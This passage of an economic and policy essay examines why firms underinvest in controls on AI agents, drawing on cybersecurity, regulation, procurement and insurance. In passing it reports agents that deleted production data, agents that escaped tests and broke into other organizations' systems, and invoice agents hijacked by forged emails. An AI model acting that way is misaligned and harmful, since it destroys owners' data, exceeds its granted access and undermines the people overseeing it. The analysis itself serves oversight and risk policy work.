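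In a hypothetical example, two companies have agents that exchange orders and invoices. Each company faces a 10% chance a year of losing $1 million through its own weak controls, and a 20% chance of the same loss through an unprotected partner. It can suffer the loss only once. A $90,000 control removes a company's own weakness but not its partner's. Buying it reduces the company's expected loss by $100,000 if the partner also has the control, but by only $80,000 if the partner doesn't, because there is a 20% chance that the partner would cause the loss anyway. The control is therefore worth buying only if the partner has it too. If both companies bought it, each would pay $90,000, but if neither has it, each has an expected loss of $280,000 and no reason to buy first.

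This is a failure of coordination, so a small push can fix it. If a large customer insists that one of the firms adopt the control, adopting it becomes worthwhile for the other. Free-riding, in which a firm relies on what others spend, is harder to fix. Lentso's (2025) thesis extends Gordon and Loeb's model to two linked firms. It finds that free-riding leads both to spend too little in one version of the model, and that letting them learn over time doesn't remove the shortfall.

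In cybersecurity, links between firms can also lead to overspending. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the same model to protection that diverts attackers to other targets. Each firm then has a reason to be better protected than its neighbors, which costs all of them money without stopping the attacks. For agents, this applies to forged invoices and hijacked accounts, but not to an agent that deletes a database by mistake, because blocking that mistake at one firm doesn't cause it at another.

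### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will make underspending worse. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Their theory gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost of automating falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying task *i* is

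*c(i) = w × t(i)/S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a strategy was sound. A firm verifies a task only if the cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. When an agent is cheaper than a person but checking costs more than the budget, the firm doesn't hold the agent back. It uses the agent unchecked, betting that its own share of the cost of failure is lower than the cost of checking.

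Suppose an agent drafts supplier contracts for a few dollars each, and one draft in a hundred contains a clause that costs $50,000 when it is discovered three years later. The expected loss is $500 per contract. A lawyer who would catch every such clause charges $300 per contract, so a firm that bears the whole loss hires the lawyer. If the firm bears only 40% of the loss, its expected share is $200, which is less than the lawyer's fee, so it signs the draft without reading it.

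In the model, the firm sets its verification budget *B* to minimize

*C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))A*

where *C* is the amount it spends on checking, *ℓ* is the price it pays for unchecked harm, *τ* is how closely its agents follow human intentions (from 0 to 1), *s* is the share of the work that it can afford to check, and *A* is the amount of work the agents do. The budget rises when the firm pays more for harm or runs more agents, and falls when the agents are more reliable. As *ℓ* approaches zero, checking falls to the bare minimum. The structure is much like that of the 40% and 10% calculations, with *ℓ* doing the work of the firm's share.

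Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to get harder over time, because experts learn by doing routine work and agents are taking that work over. Using AI to check AI appears to lower the cost of verification, but a checker built like the agent may miss the same errors.

The paper has no data on firms, and it assumes the penalty for shared blind spots instead of measuring it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also argues that agents often cut the cost of producing work more than the cost of defending it, but predicts that the gap will narrow wherever checking is hard only because nobody has built the tools. A larger problem with the argument, at least for external controls, is that many of these controls don't require anyone to judge the work. A token with narrow permissions or a 48-hour undo would have prevented most of PocketOS's trouble at almost no cost per action. The theory fits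 best where bad work is hard to tell from good, as with a contract or a forecast.

### How much of the loss comes back

One reply is that a deployer bears far more of the loss than its legal liability suggests. Customers can leave, refuse to renew, or demand before signing that the deployer promise to cover their losses (an indemnity). Replit, for example, gave a refund and made fixes without a court order.

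The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Such breaches often hurt earnings significantly in the same year, but their long-term effect on results such as the share price was usually not significant. They also often led to changes among the senior executives. A manager who could lose a job over an incident may therefore want more protection than the shareholders would. However, all four companies were large enough to make the news, and a small deployer's next customer may never hear about its failure.

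The reply matters even if it is only partly right. In the table, raising the firm's share of the loss from 10% to 40% removes $400,000 of the $468,000 in avoidable cost. If customers and contracts raise the firm's share even that far, the remaining underspending is a modest problem.

They can do this only when the injured party knows what happened and has business to withdraw. The rental firms could leave PocketOS, but the renters probably hadn't heard of it, and the victims that Anthropic contacted hadn't known they had anything to complain about. The argument that firms spend too little is much stronger when the harm falls on strangers.

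### Learning from what has already happened

None of this explains why spending would rise after an incident. If a firm spends nothing because others bear 90% of the loss, an incident gives it no reason to change unless it discovers that its own share is bigger than it thought. Explaining the rise therefore requires a claim about how managers learn.

Some of the best evidence on learning from rare events comes from homeowners. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied purchases of flood insurance in the United States from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 large regional floods. The federal government sets the premiums and doesn't raise them for a home that has flooded, so a change in purchases after a flood probably reflects a change in beliefs about flood risk. Residents also had access to detailed flood maps and decades of records, so one more flood gave them very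 little information that they couldn't have looked up.

Gallagher compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in flooded communities with the number in the year before the flood, after allowing for fixed differences between communities and for statewide changes each year. There was no trend before the flood. The number rose 8% in the year of the flood, reached 9% above its starting level a year later and then declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the starting level. A town with 100 insured households before the flood would have had about 109 at the peak. Most people did not react, and Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the country are still uninsured.

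Other results in the study are harder to explain as careful learning. Floods that caused less costly damage raised purchases as much as those that caused more. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one reacted about a third as strongly, and they reacted just as much when their own flood history was quite different from that of the flooded community. Gallagher simulated residents who gave full weight to fifty years of flood records, and their beliefs did not rise and fall the way purchases did. The pattern fits people who forget old floods, or newcomers who never knew about them. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, but they did not jump more after a flood in areas with more people moving in.

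The dry communities suggest a way to tell this view from the view that waiting is sound. A firm that waits in order to learn should respond most to an incident at a company that uses similar agents for similar work, while a firm that reacts to vivid news will respond to whatever is in the headlines, such as a laboratory's hacking test, even if it has little to do with the firm's own invoice agent.

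Unlike homeowners, a firm may have staff whose job is to remember past incidents. But if executives leave after a major breach, the firm loses the people who learned the most from it. Henry Green, who runs the insurance broker Assured, says in *Why Cybersecurity Investments Come Too Late* (Bradbury, 2024) that board members who have been through a cyber incident argue especially strongly for insurance. He also says that firms seldom drop cyber insurance once they have it, which differs from the decline in homeowners' coverage after floods. This is the impression of someone who sells the insurance and publishes the magazine, but it's plausible that firms keep a control once they have budgeted for it.

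A long memory doesn't help much with agents anyway, because there is little to remember. Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods, which a town may experience decades apart, with a cluster of cancer cases within three years. Homeowners' response to the cancer cases did fit a model in which people use all available information. Agent incidents are recent and close together, so managers may learn from them better than homeowners learn from floods, if they hear about them.

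A firm that spends only in response to incidents may not learn of the incidents it has. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organizations that wait to invest in their ability to respond until the number, severity or cost of incidents reaches a set level. In the simulation, the investment comes late and a reinforcing loop keeps managers unaware of their risks. The loop probably arises because a firm with little monitoring detects few incidents, concludes that it has few and doesn't increase its monitoring budget. The simulation involves no real firms, so it can't show how common the loop is. But even OpenAI was slow to recognize its own incident, and most deployers watch their agents less closely than OpenAI does.

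A firm may have no recorded agent incidents because its security prevents them or because it fails to detect them. A manager deciding whether to renew the monitoring contract can't tell which from the record alone.

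## The view that law and customers drive adoption

On this view, firms adopt controls when a regulator, an auditor or a customer asks for them, and their own estimate of potential losses hardly matters. A manager who can't tell whether a monitoring tool prevents anything may still have a good reason to renew it if the firm's largest customer insists on one.

### How a requirement changes the calculation

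A firm deciding for itself whether to adopt a control has to estimate how much loss the control would prevent, and for agents that estimate is mostly guesswork. When a law or customer requires the control, the firm can more easily compare its price with a fine or a lost sale.

In the earlier example, the firm that bears 40% of any loss pays $300,000 on average for protection and its share of the remaining losses. If a law required the full $216,000 of protection, that total would rise by $43,000, to about $343,000. The firm will comply if it expects fines for refusing to exceed the increase, so a 5% chance of a $1 million fine is enough. The firm that bears only 10% of the loss will comply only if the chance of the same fine is at least about 15%. Enforcement therefore has to be toughest on the firms that have the least to lose from an incident.

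A customer can have the same effect without a fine. A software company might hope to sell to a bank that insists on controls costing $80,000 a year. If the contract would bring in $300,000 of profit a year, the company should buy the controls even if it believes they prevent nothing.

A legal deadline also takes away the option to wait, provided that firms believe the deadline will hold.

### What the law requires so far

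Most of the new AI laws apply to the companies that develop models. Companies that deploy them have fewer duties, and the most demanding of those haven't taken effect yet.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of AI in areas such as hiring and credit | Human oversight, monitoring, logs | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
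| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessment and incident reports | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
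| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer frontier AI to others | A working shut-off; incident reports within 15 days | Still a bill | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to requiring external controls. A deployer must monitor how the system runs, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and assign trained people to oversee it. The provider must design the system so that a person can stop it.

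These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents European leasing companies. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators changed the dates because the technical standards for how to comply and the national assessment bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

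The delay shows that firms can have reason to wait even when the law sets a deadline. A firm that finished a $600,000 rebuild of its agent controls in time for the old deadline spent the money 16 months before it had to. At a discount rate of 10%, that cost it about $72,000, although it also got 16 months of protection. Some firms will remember this the next time legislators set a date. Colorado gave them another reason to hesitate when it postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI in 2025, before the law had applied to anyone.

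The amendment also softened a duty that covers nearly every deployer. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026, including, for example, the requirement that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. This helps customers but doesn't limit what an agent can do.

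Even when the high-risk rules start, they won't cover many agents. They will cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the manufacturer's invoice agent or a coding agent like those that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS. The list of high-risk uses mainly concerns harm to people's safety and rights, and an agent that can empty a company's bank account may pose little threat to either.

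### Regulators and the 2026 incidents

The first test of the EU's enforcement powers involves developers. In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

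The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over whether the Act covers a model that escapes its test environment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers them.

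The main American proposal has a similar gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the whole system down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order for 25 days could cost a company that barely met the revenue threshold a year's revenue from the system.

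The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, so the breach probably drew attention to the bill rather than inspiring it.

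In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill, but Congress had no timetable then for voting on any of its AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

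An ordinary deployer would have no duties under the House bill because it doesn't sell access to a frontier model, but it could lose the model its agents run on. The bill tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A deployer whose agents run its supply chain might want this fallback anyway, since models also go offline for more ordinary reasons.

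State laws may change too. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections. For now, California's law is in force and New York's starts in January, but both apply to frontier developers.

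Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers deployers and may be more useful to them. It bans certain intentional misuses of AI, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm can't cure. A firm has a defense if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This defense partly offsets the problem, described in the previous section, that a firm may avoid collecting records that others could use against it.

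Older laws may matter more to the typical deployer. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, requires firms to secure personal data and usually to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, whether an agent or an employee caused it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls behind their financial reports, and outside auditors check those controls at the larger companies. If the invoice agent's owner is one of those larger companies, an auditor is likely to ask who can change a supplier's bank details and who approves the payment, and to object if the agent does both.

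### What customers ask for

A company that sells software to large organizations usually faces its first demanding security review during a sale, when the buyer sends a questionnaire that can run to hundreds of questions. If the product contains agents, the buyer might ask which systems they can reach, whether each has its own account, how long the seller keeps the logs and who can switch the agents off. A false answer can lead to a claim for misrepresentation, so a seller that lacks a control has to either adopt it or admit that it hasn't.

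The contract then makes some of the answers binding. It may require the seller to report an incident within a day or two, or to get human approval before an agent changes the customer's records. An audit right lets the customer, or somebody it hires, check that the seller complies. Many customers don't want to inspect every supplier, so they ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. The usual ones for security are ISO 27001 and SOC 2, while ISO 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. Customers may reject a seller that lacks these documents before negotiating a price.

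This changes who argues for the control inside the firm. A sales director who has a bank waiting to sign, and can say exactly when the money is needed, has a much stronger case than a security manager asking for $80,000 to prevent a hypothetical loss.

Customers also pass legal duties on to firms that the law doesn't regulate directly. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to put certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support important functions, the terms must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A ten-person company that sells an agent to a bank will therefore get requirements from the bank's procurement department, even if no financial regulator ever contacts it.

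The payment card industry built a similar system mostly through contracts. The card networks require merchants to follow a security standard, PCI DSS, and enforce it through the banks that process merchants' payments. In late 2006 Visa offered those banks $20 million in incentives and threatened to fine them $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that hadn't shown compliance by the deadline. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that about three quarters of the largest American merchants had shown compliance. Merchants could hardly refuse, because they would have risked losing the ability to take cards.

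Few buyers have that much power. A bank can rewrite a small supplier's contract, but a small company renting computing space from a cloud provider accepts the standard terms. PocketOS was in that position with Railway. Its own customers, the car rental firms, probably didn't ask which tokens its coding agent could find. Customers also protect themselves first. A rental firm might have demanded backups, but it had little reason to insist on compensation for its renters. Procurement therefore works best where a large buyer would suffer the harm itself, and does little for the strangers whose losses the last section described.

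### Evidence that requirements move budgets

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, and most of it relies on what managers say about their own decisions. In *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2018) surveyed American firms and found that those that treated cybersecurity as an important part of their controls over financial reporting tended to invest more in it. This fits the idea that auditors influence budgets, but careful managers might take internal control seriously and spend more on security even without pressure from auditors.

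*Information Security Investments* (Weishäupl, Yasasin and Schryen, 2018) studied a small number of firms in depth and found that external factors, including industry conditions, largely drove their security investments. The firms had no standard process for deciding what to buy, hardly measured whether it worked and learned from experience only ad hoc. These findings fit poorly with models in which a firm carefully compares marginal costs and benefits. If a firm hardly measures its losses, the only definite figure it has when discussing an investment may come from an outside demand.

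Breach-notification laws allow a test that doesn't depend on managers' accounts. They took effect at different times in different states, starting with California in 2003, so researchers can compare states before and after. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. Some of that reduction may have come from consumers who heard about a breach and protected themselves. Murciano-Goroff (2019) examined firms' investment more directly, using the age of their web server software, and found that disclosure laws made the software only slightly more up to date.

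So a duty to disclose seems to have a fairly small effect. These laws make an incident more expensive, but they don't specify which control to buy, and the firm still has to estimate how likely an incident is. The card networks' rules were closer to the fixed requirement that this view describes, and the response to them was much larger, although Visa was reporting on its own program.

For AI, the claim that regulation creates demand comes mainly from firms that advise the industry. The research company Gartner predicts in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that AI regulation will reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030. It says this is turning governance platforms, which track a firm's AI systems and enforce its policies on them, "from nice-to-have to a critical necessity". It puts the market for these platforms at $492 million for 2026.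 Gartner has an interest in that market growing because it sells advice to both technology providers and their customers.

Gartner also surveyed 360 organizations in 2025 and found that those with a governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of being a well-run organization with money to spend, and it doesn't show whether the buyers acted because of a law.

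ABI Research's *The Issue of AI Governance at WEF 2026* similarly predicts that European and South Korean rules will push deployers toward the controls that software vendors build into their platforms. However, South Korea's law caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. Gartner and ABI Research both published their forecasts before the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. If those rules were the main source of demand, sales should have weakened after July.

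ABI Research cites a survey by Okta, which sells identity controls, in which 91% of organizations used AI agents but only 10% thought they had a well-developed governance strategy. That 10% would probably be higher if outside demands were already strong. Few AI statutes require ordinary deployers to control their agents, so for now customers and auditors look like a more plausible explanation than those statutes for the controls these deployers have.

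### Whether rules buy paperwork

A firm that adopts a control to satisfy someone else may choose the cheapest one that will do so. In September 2013, an assessor certified that the retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, intruders began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its systems.

Paperwork can even make a firm less safe if its budget is fixed. The firm in the earlier example that bears its whole loss spends $216,000 on protection. If $60,000 of that now has to go on documents that prevent nothing, its expected loss rises from $316,000 to about $390,000 a year, even though it complies fully. Gordon and colleagues argued in 2015 that the effect of regulation on security spending depends on whether firms already use the best mix of measures and whether they are able and willing to spend more. A firm with a poor mix may be able to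 meet a new rule by rearranging its budget.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) offers some support for this worry. Health care organizations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This may be because an organization acting voluntarily starts with its own worst weakness, while a regulator has to write one rule for everybody. Or the organizations that needed pushing may have been worse at running the controls.

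Defenders of requirements can reply that many firms would otherwise have no controls at all. The firm that bears 10% of its losses spends nothing, so a rule that wastes a third of the money it forces the firm to spend would still prevent a lot of harm. If the rule made the firm spend $150,000, $100,000 would buy real protection and, using the same numbers, reduce the expected loss by $500,000, most of it other people's. Some of what managers call paperwork is also useful. Without an inventory of its agents, for example, a firm may not know what to switch off.

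The objection is most convincing when a rule requires a policy or a risk assessment, because a firm can write either without changing what its agents can do. It is weaker when a rule specifies a control that an outsider can test. Even Gartner, which expects regulation to increase software sales, says that "point-in-time audits are simply not enough" and recommends continuous checks. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would verify an ordered shutdown through audits, system data or on-site inspection. A customer can do something similar on a small scale by deleting a test database and asking the supplier to restore it.

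## The view that insurers will make firms adopt controls

An insurer that covers losses caused by AI agents pays when a customer's controls fail, so it has a reason to check that the customer has a working shut-off and not just a written procedure. In what scholars call "regulation by insurance", insurers inspect firms, set conditions and charge more for higher risk, and firms comply because they need the cover.

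In July 2026, Trout and colleagues made the fullest case that insurers will make firms adopt controls on AI agents. The paper's 37 authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers, though the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain if readers agreed. They argue that an insurer has more at stake than an ordinary AI auditor, because an insurer that covers a dangerous agent has to pay the claims, while an auditor that passes one may lose some reputation.

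Insurers can also act as gatekeepers, because many customers and lenders won't deal with an uninsured firm. The insurer then decides which controls the firm needs to get coverage.

### From application to claim

Suppose the manufacturer with the invoice agent applies for affirmative cover, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure the firm and on what terms, asks whether the agent only prepares payments or also sends them, which records it can access, and how the firm would undo a mistake.

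Trout and colleagues would also ask whether the person in charge of the agent can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". This rule allows an agent to do at most two of three risky things: process input from untrusted sources, read private data, and either communicate externally or make important internal changes. The invoice agent does all three. It reads emails from strangers, sees suppliers' bank details and sends money, so a forged invoice could trick it into paying a thief. The firm could fix this by not letting the agent change bank details or send payments on its own.

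Testers then check the firm's answers. They might run 1,000 sample invoices through the agent to see how often it fails in ordinary work, and then attack it to see how much money they can extract with a forged email. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audit, with time between them for the firm to fix the problems found in the first. The results affect the premium. A defense that makes a certain kind of hijacking impossible should earn a bigger discount than a filter that a clever attacker can get past.

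An agent can change a lot over the year that a policy usually lasts, so the insurer would repeat the tests about every quarter. It would charge more or refuse to renew if the firm left problems unfixed. Later, cloud and model companies could send insurers data on which tools a customer's agent uses and whether its approval steps trigger.

If the agent pays a thief anyway, the insurer sends specialists to stop it and limit the damage. A claims adjuster then compares the logs with the firm's insurance application. If the firm promised human approval for new bank details and the logs show none, the insurer may refuse to pay. After a major claim, a forensic report identifies the control that failed, and the insurer can ask the next applicant about that control.

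This last step could give insurers an advantage over individual deployers. The firm in the earlier example, which was unsure whether its annual risk of a $4 million incident was 10% or 0.5%, needed 15 years without an incident to change its mind. An insurer with 200 similar customers would see about 20 incidents a year if the risk were 10% and about one if it were 0.5%. If the incidents were independent, the insurer would know which figure was right within a year.

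Most of this is still a proposal. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent cover, meaning that the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses. An insurer that hasn't noticed it covers agents is unlikely to ask about the agents' permissions. In a survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately.

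### What insurers did for earlier technologies

Trout and colleagues draw much of their optimism from history. In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. UL wrote standards and tested products, and its mark became a common condition for getting insurance. Building codes later required many products to carry a mark from UL or a similar body.

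The report's figures on UL don't show that pressure from insurers reduced fires. They concern a recent device, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when faulty wiring sparks. UL introduced a standard for it in 1996, and the US electrical code began to require it in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. However, home fires as a whole also became less common over those years, and the device spread because a code required it. Insurers deserve credit for starting UL, a testing body that has outlasted their funding.

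The figures for anesthesiology are more impressive. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists access to their files on settled claims. The society's Closed Claims Project looked for patterns in the files and recommended safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

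It's hard to say how much of this came from insurance, because the project began only in the mid-1980s, when hospitals were also starting to use monitors that continuously measure blood oxygen. The two causes overlap, since the claims files helped show why such monitoring mattered. The doctors' own society also did much of the work. For agents, the lesson may be that insurers' claims files are valuable when people outside the insurer can study them.

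Nuclear insurers were good at judging risk with little data. In the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A later study found this was the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of 1 in 20,000. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators realized how much of the damage to their own plants they would have to pay for. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data, backed by a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

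Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't all be credited to the mutual. Nuclear operators had an unusual reason to watch each other, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. A car rental software company has no such reason to watch how a furniture maker runs its invoice agent. A mutual like the nuclear industry's seems better suited to the few companies that develop frontier models, and Trout and colleagues propose one for them.

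### When insurance makes firms less careful

Insurance can also increase losses through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more losses than moral hazard causes.

In the earlier spending example, suppose the firm that bears its whole loss buys a policy that pays 80% of any loss, at a premium that doesn't depend on its controls. It now bears 20% of the loss, so its best spending falls from $216,000 to (√2 − 1)/0.00001, or about $41,000. The insurer could respond by requiring $150,000 of controls.

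| Firm | Spending on controls | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bears its whole loss, no insurance | $216,000 | $316,000 |
| Same firm, insured for 80%, no conditions | $41,000 | $707,000 |
| Same firm, insured for 80%, insurer requires controls | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Can pay only 10% of the loss, no insurance | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Same firm, insured, insurer requires controls | $150,000 | $400,000 |

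The requirement reduces the first firm's expected losses by over $300,000, but that firm is still less safe than it was without insurance. The same requirement is a large improvement at the second firm.

The second firm has little reason to buy the policy. Without the controls, it has a 20% chance of losing its $500,000 in assets, an average loss of $100,000. The controls would cut that chance to 8%, so a premium of $40,000 would just cover the insurer's expected payout. But the premium and the controls together would cost the firm $190,000, to remove an average loss of $100,000. Only a very cautious owner would accept that, unless a customer or a law required the insurance.

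Trout reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI developers. Insurers can improve safety most where firms couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or where overconfidence and competition lead firms to neglect rare disasters. They can do less about small losses and harm to a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes firms for those. Trout thinks insurance is unlikely to bring these benefits to frontier developers unless the government makes it compulsory, and favors a single specialized insurer that covers only catastrophes.

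Moral hazard may be a smaller problem in practice than in the table. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. A firm that bears the other 72% would still spend about $168,000 in the example. But an insurer that pays 28% of the loss gains much less from prevention than the firm.

For now, many insurers are excluding AI losses rather than making firms adopt controls. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays a report that US state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude these losses. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed such exclusions. An exclusion doesn't specify which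 controls a firm should adopt, but it avoids moral hazard because the firm bears its own losses.

### Why cyber insurers seldom improved security

People once had the same hopes for cyber insurance. In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that premium discounts would lead firms to choose safer systems. The US Department of Homeland Security believed insurers would find out which controls worked and reward firms for using them, so in 2012 it held a roundtable on how to help the market grow. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, say the market grew but did little to strengthen its customers' security, and they expect the same with AI.

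Insurers never had good data on cyber incidents. The law didn't require firms to report most of them, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers didn't expect the surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that AI accidents might be easier to predict than deliberate attacks, but they think AI is changing too quickly for this to help much outside a few narrow uses.

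Even an insurer's own claims files may not show which controls failed. Insurers usually supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of a breach. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could help someone suing the firm. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), lawyers lead these investigations partly because they are thought to be able to keep the findings confidential. The forensic report that Trout and colleagues want after a major agent claim would face the same problem.

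Insurers also had trouble judging applicants. Most relied on questionnaires, which can't reveal, for example, that a firm with multi-factor authentication forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. A question about an agent's permissions could fail in the same way. PocketOS could have honestly answered that its coding agent was working in a test environment, even though the agent could reach live data.

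In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore report on interviews with nine underwriters at Lloyd's and review other studies. One study of insurers' filings with US regulators found that 45% of the pricing formulas did not include security. An underwriter told them, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Brokers, who arrange insurance for firms, often persuaded underwriters to assess large clients in a meeting or phone call instead of using a form, and some questions went unanswered.

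Competition helps explain why insurers accepted this. Brokers sent clients to the insurers with the easiest applications, so strict insurers lost business. Many brokers earn a percentage of the premium, which gives them little reason to negotiate a lower price in return for stricter conditions. The payment card companies avoided this problem by agreeing on one security standard, but Woods and Moore think insurers would probably break competition law if they did the same. Trout and colleagues also blame competition, and want reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and industry bodies to push for minimum controls.

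Insurers rarely wrote basic security duties into their contracts either. In the first case of its kind, an insurer refused to cover a breach at Cottage Health, a hospital group, because the group had left factory settings in place and used software that no longer received security updates, contrary to what it had stated in its insurance application. Many people in the industry thought the group should have negotiated such terms out of its contract. An insurer that often refuses claims over a missed update will lose customers, because they are buying a promise to pay.

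Insurers did better after an incident. All nine underwriters believed that the lawyers and technical experts they provided reduced losses. When an AI agent causes an accident, a specialist who can quickly stop the runaway process and restore the data could be worth a lot, even if the insurer did nothing to prevent it. Still, Woods and Moore conclude that cyber insurance "appears to be a weak form of governance at present".

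Cyber insurance may encourage some attacks. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that the ransoms insurers pay help fund more hacking, which increases demand for insurance. This could happen when criminals hijack a firm's agent and demand money, but not when an agent deletes a database by mistake.

### The evidence in insurers' favor

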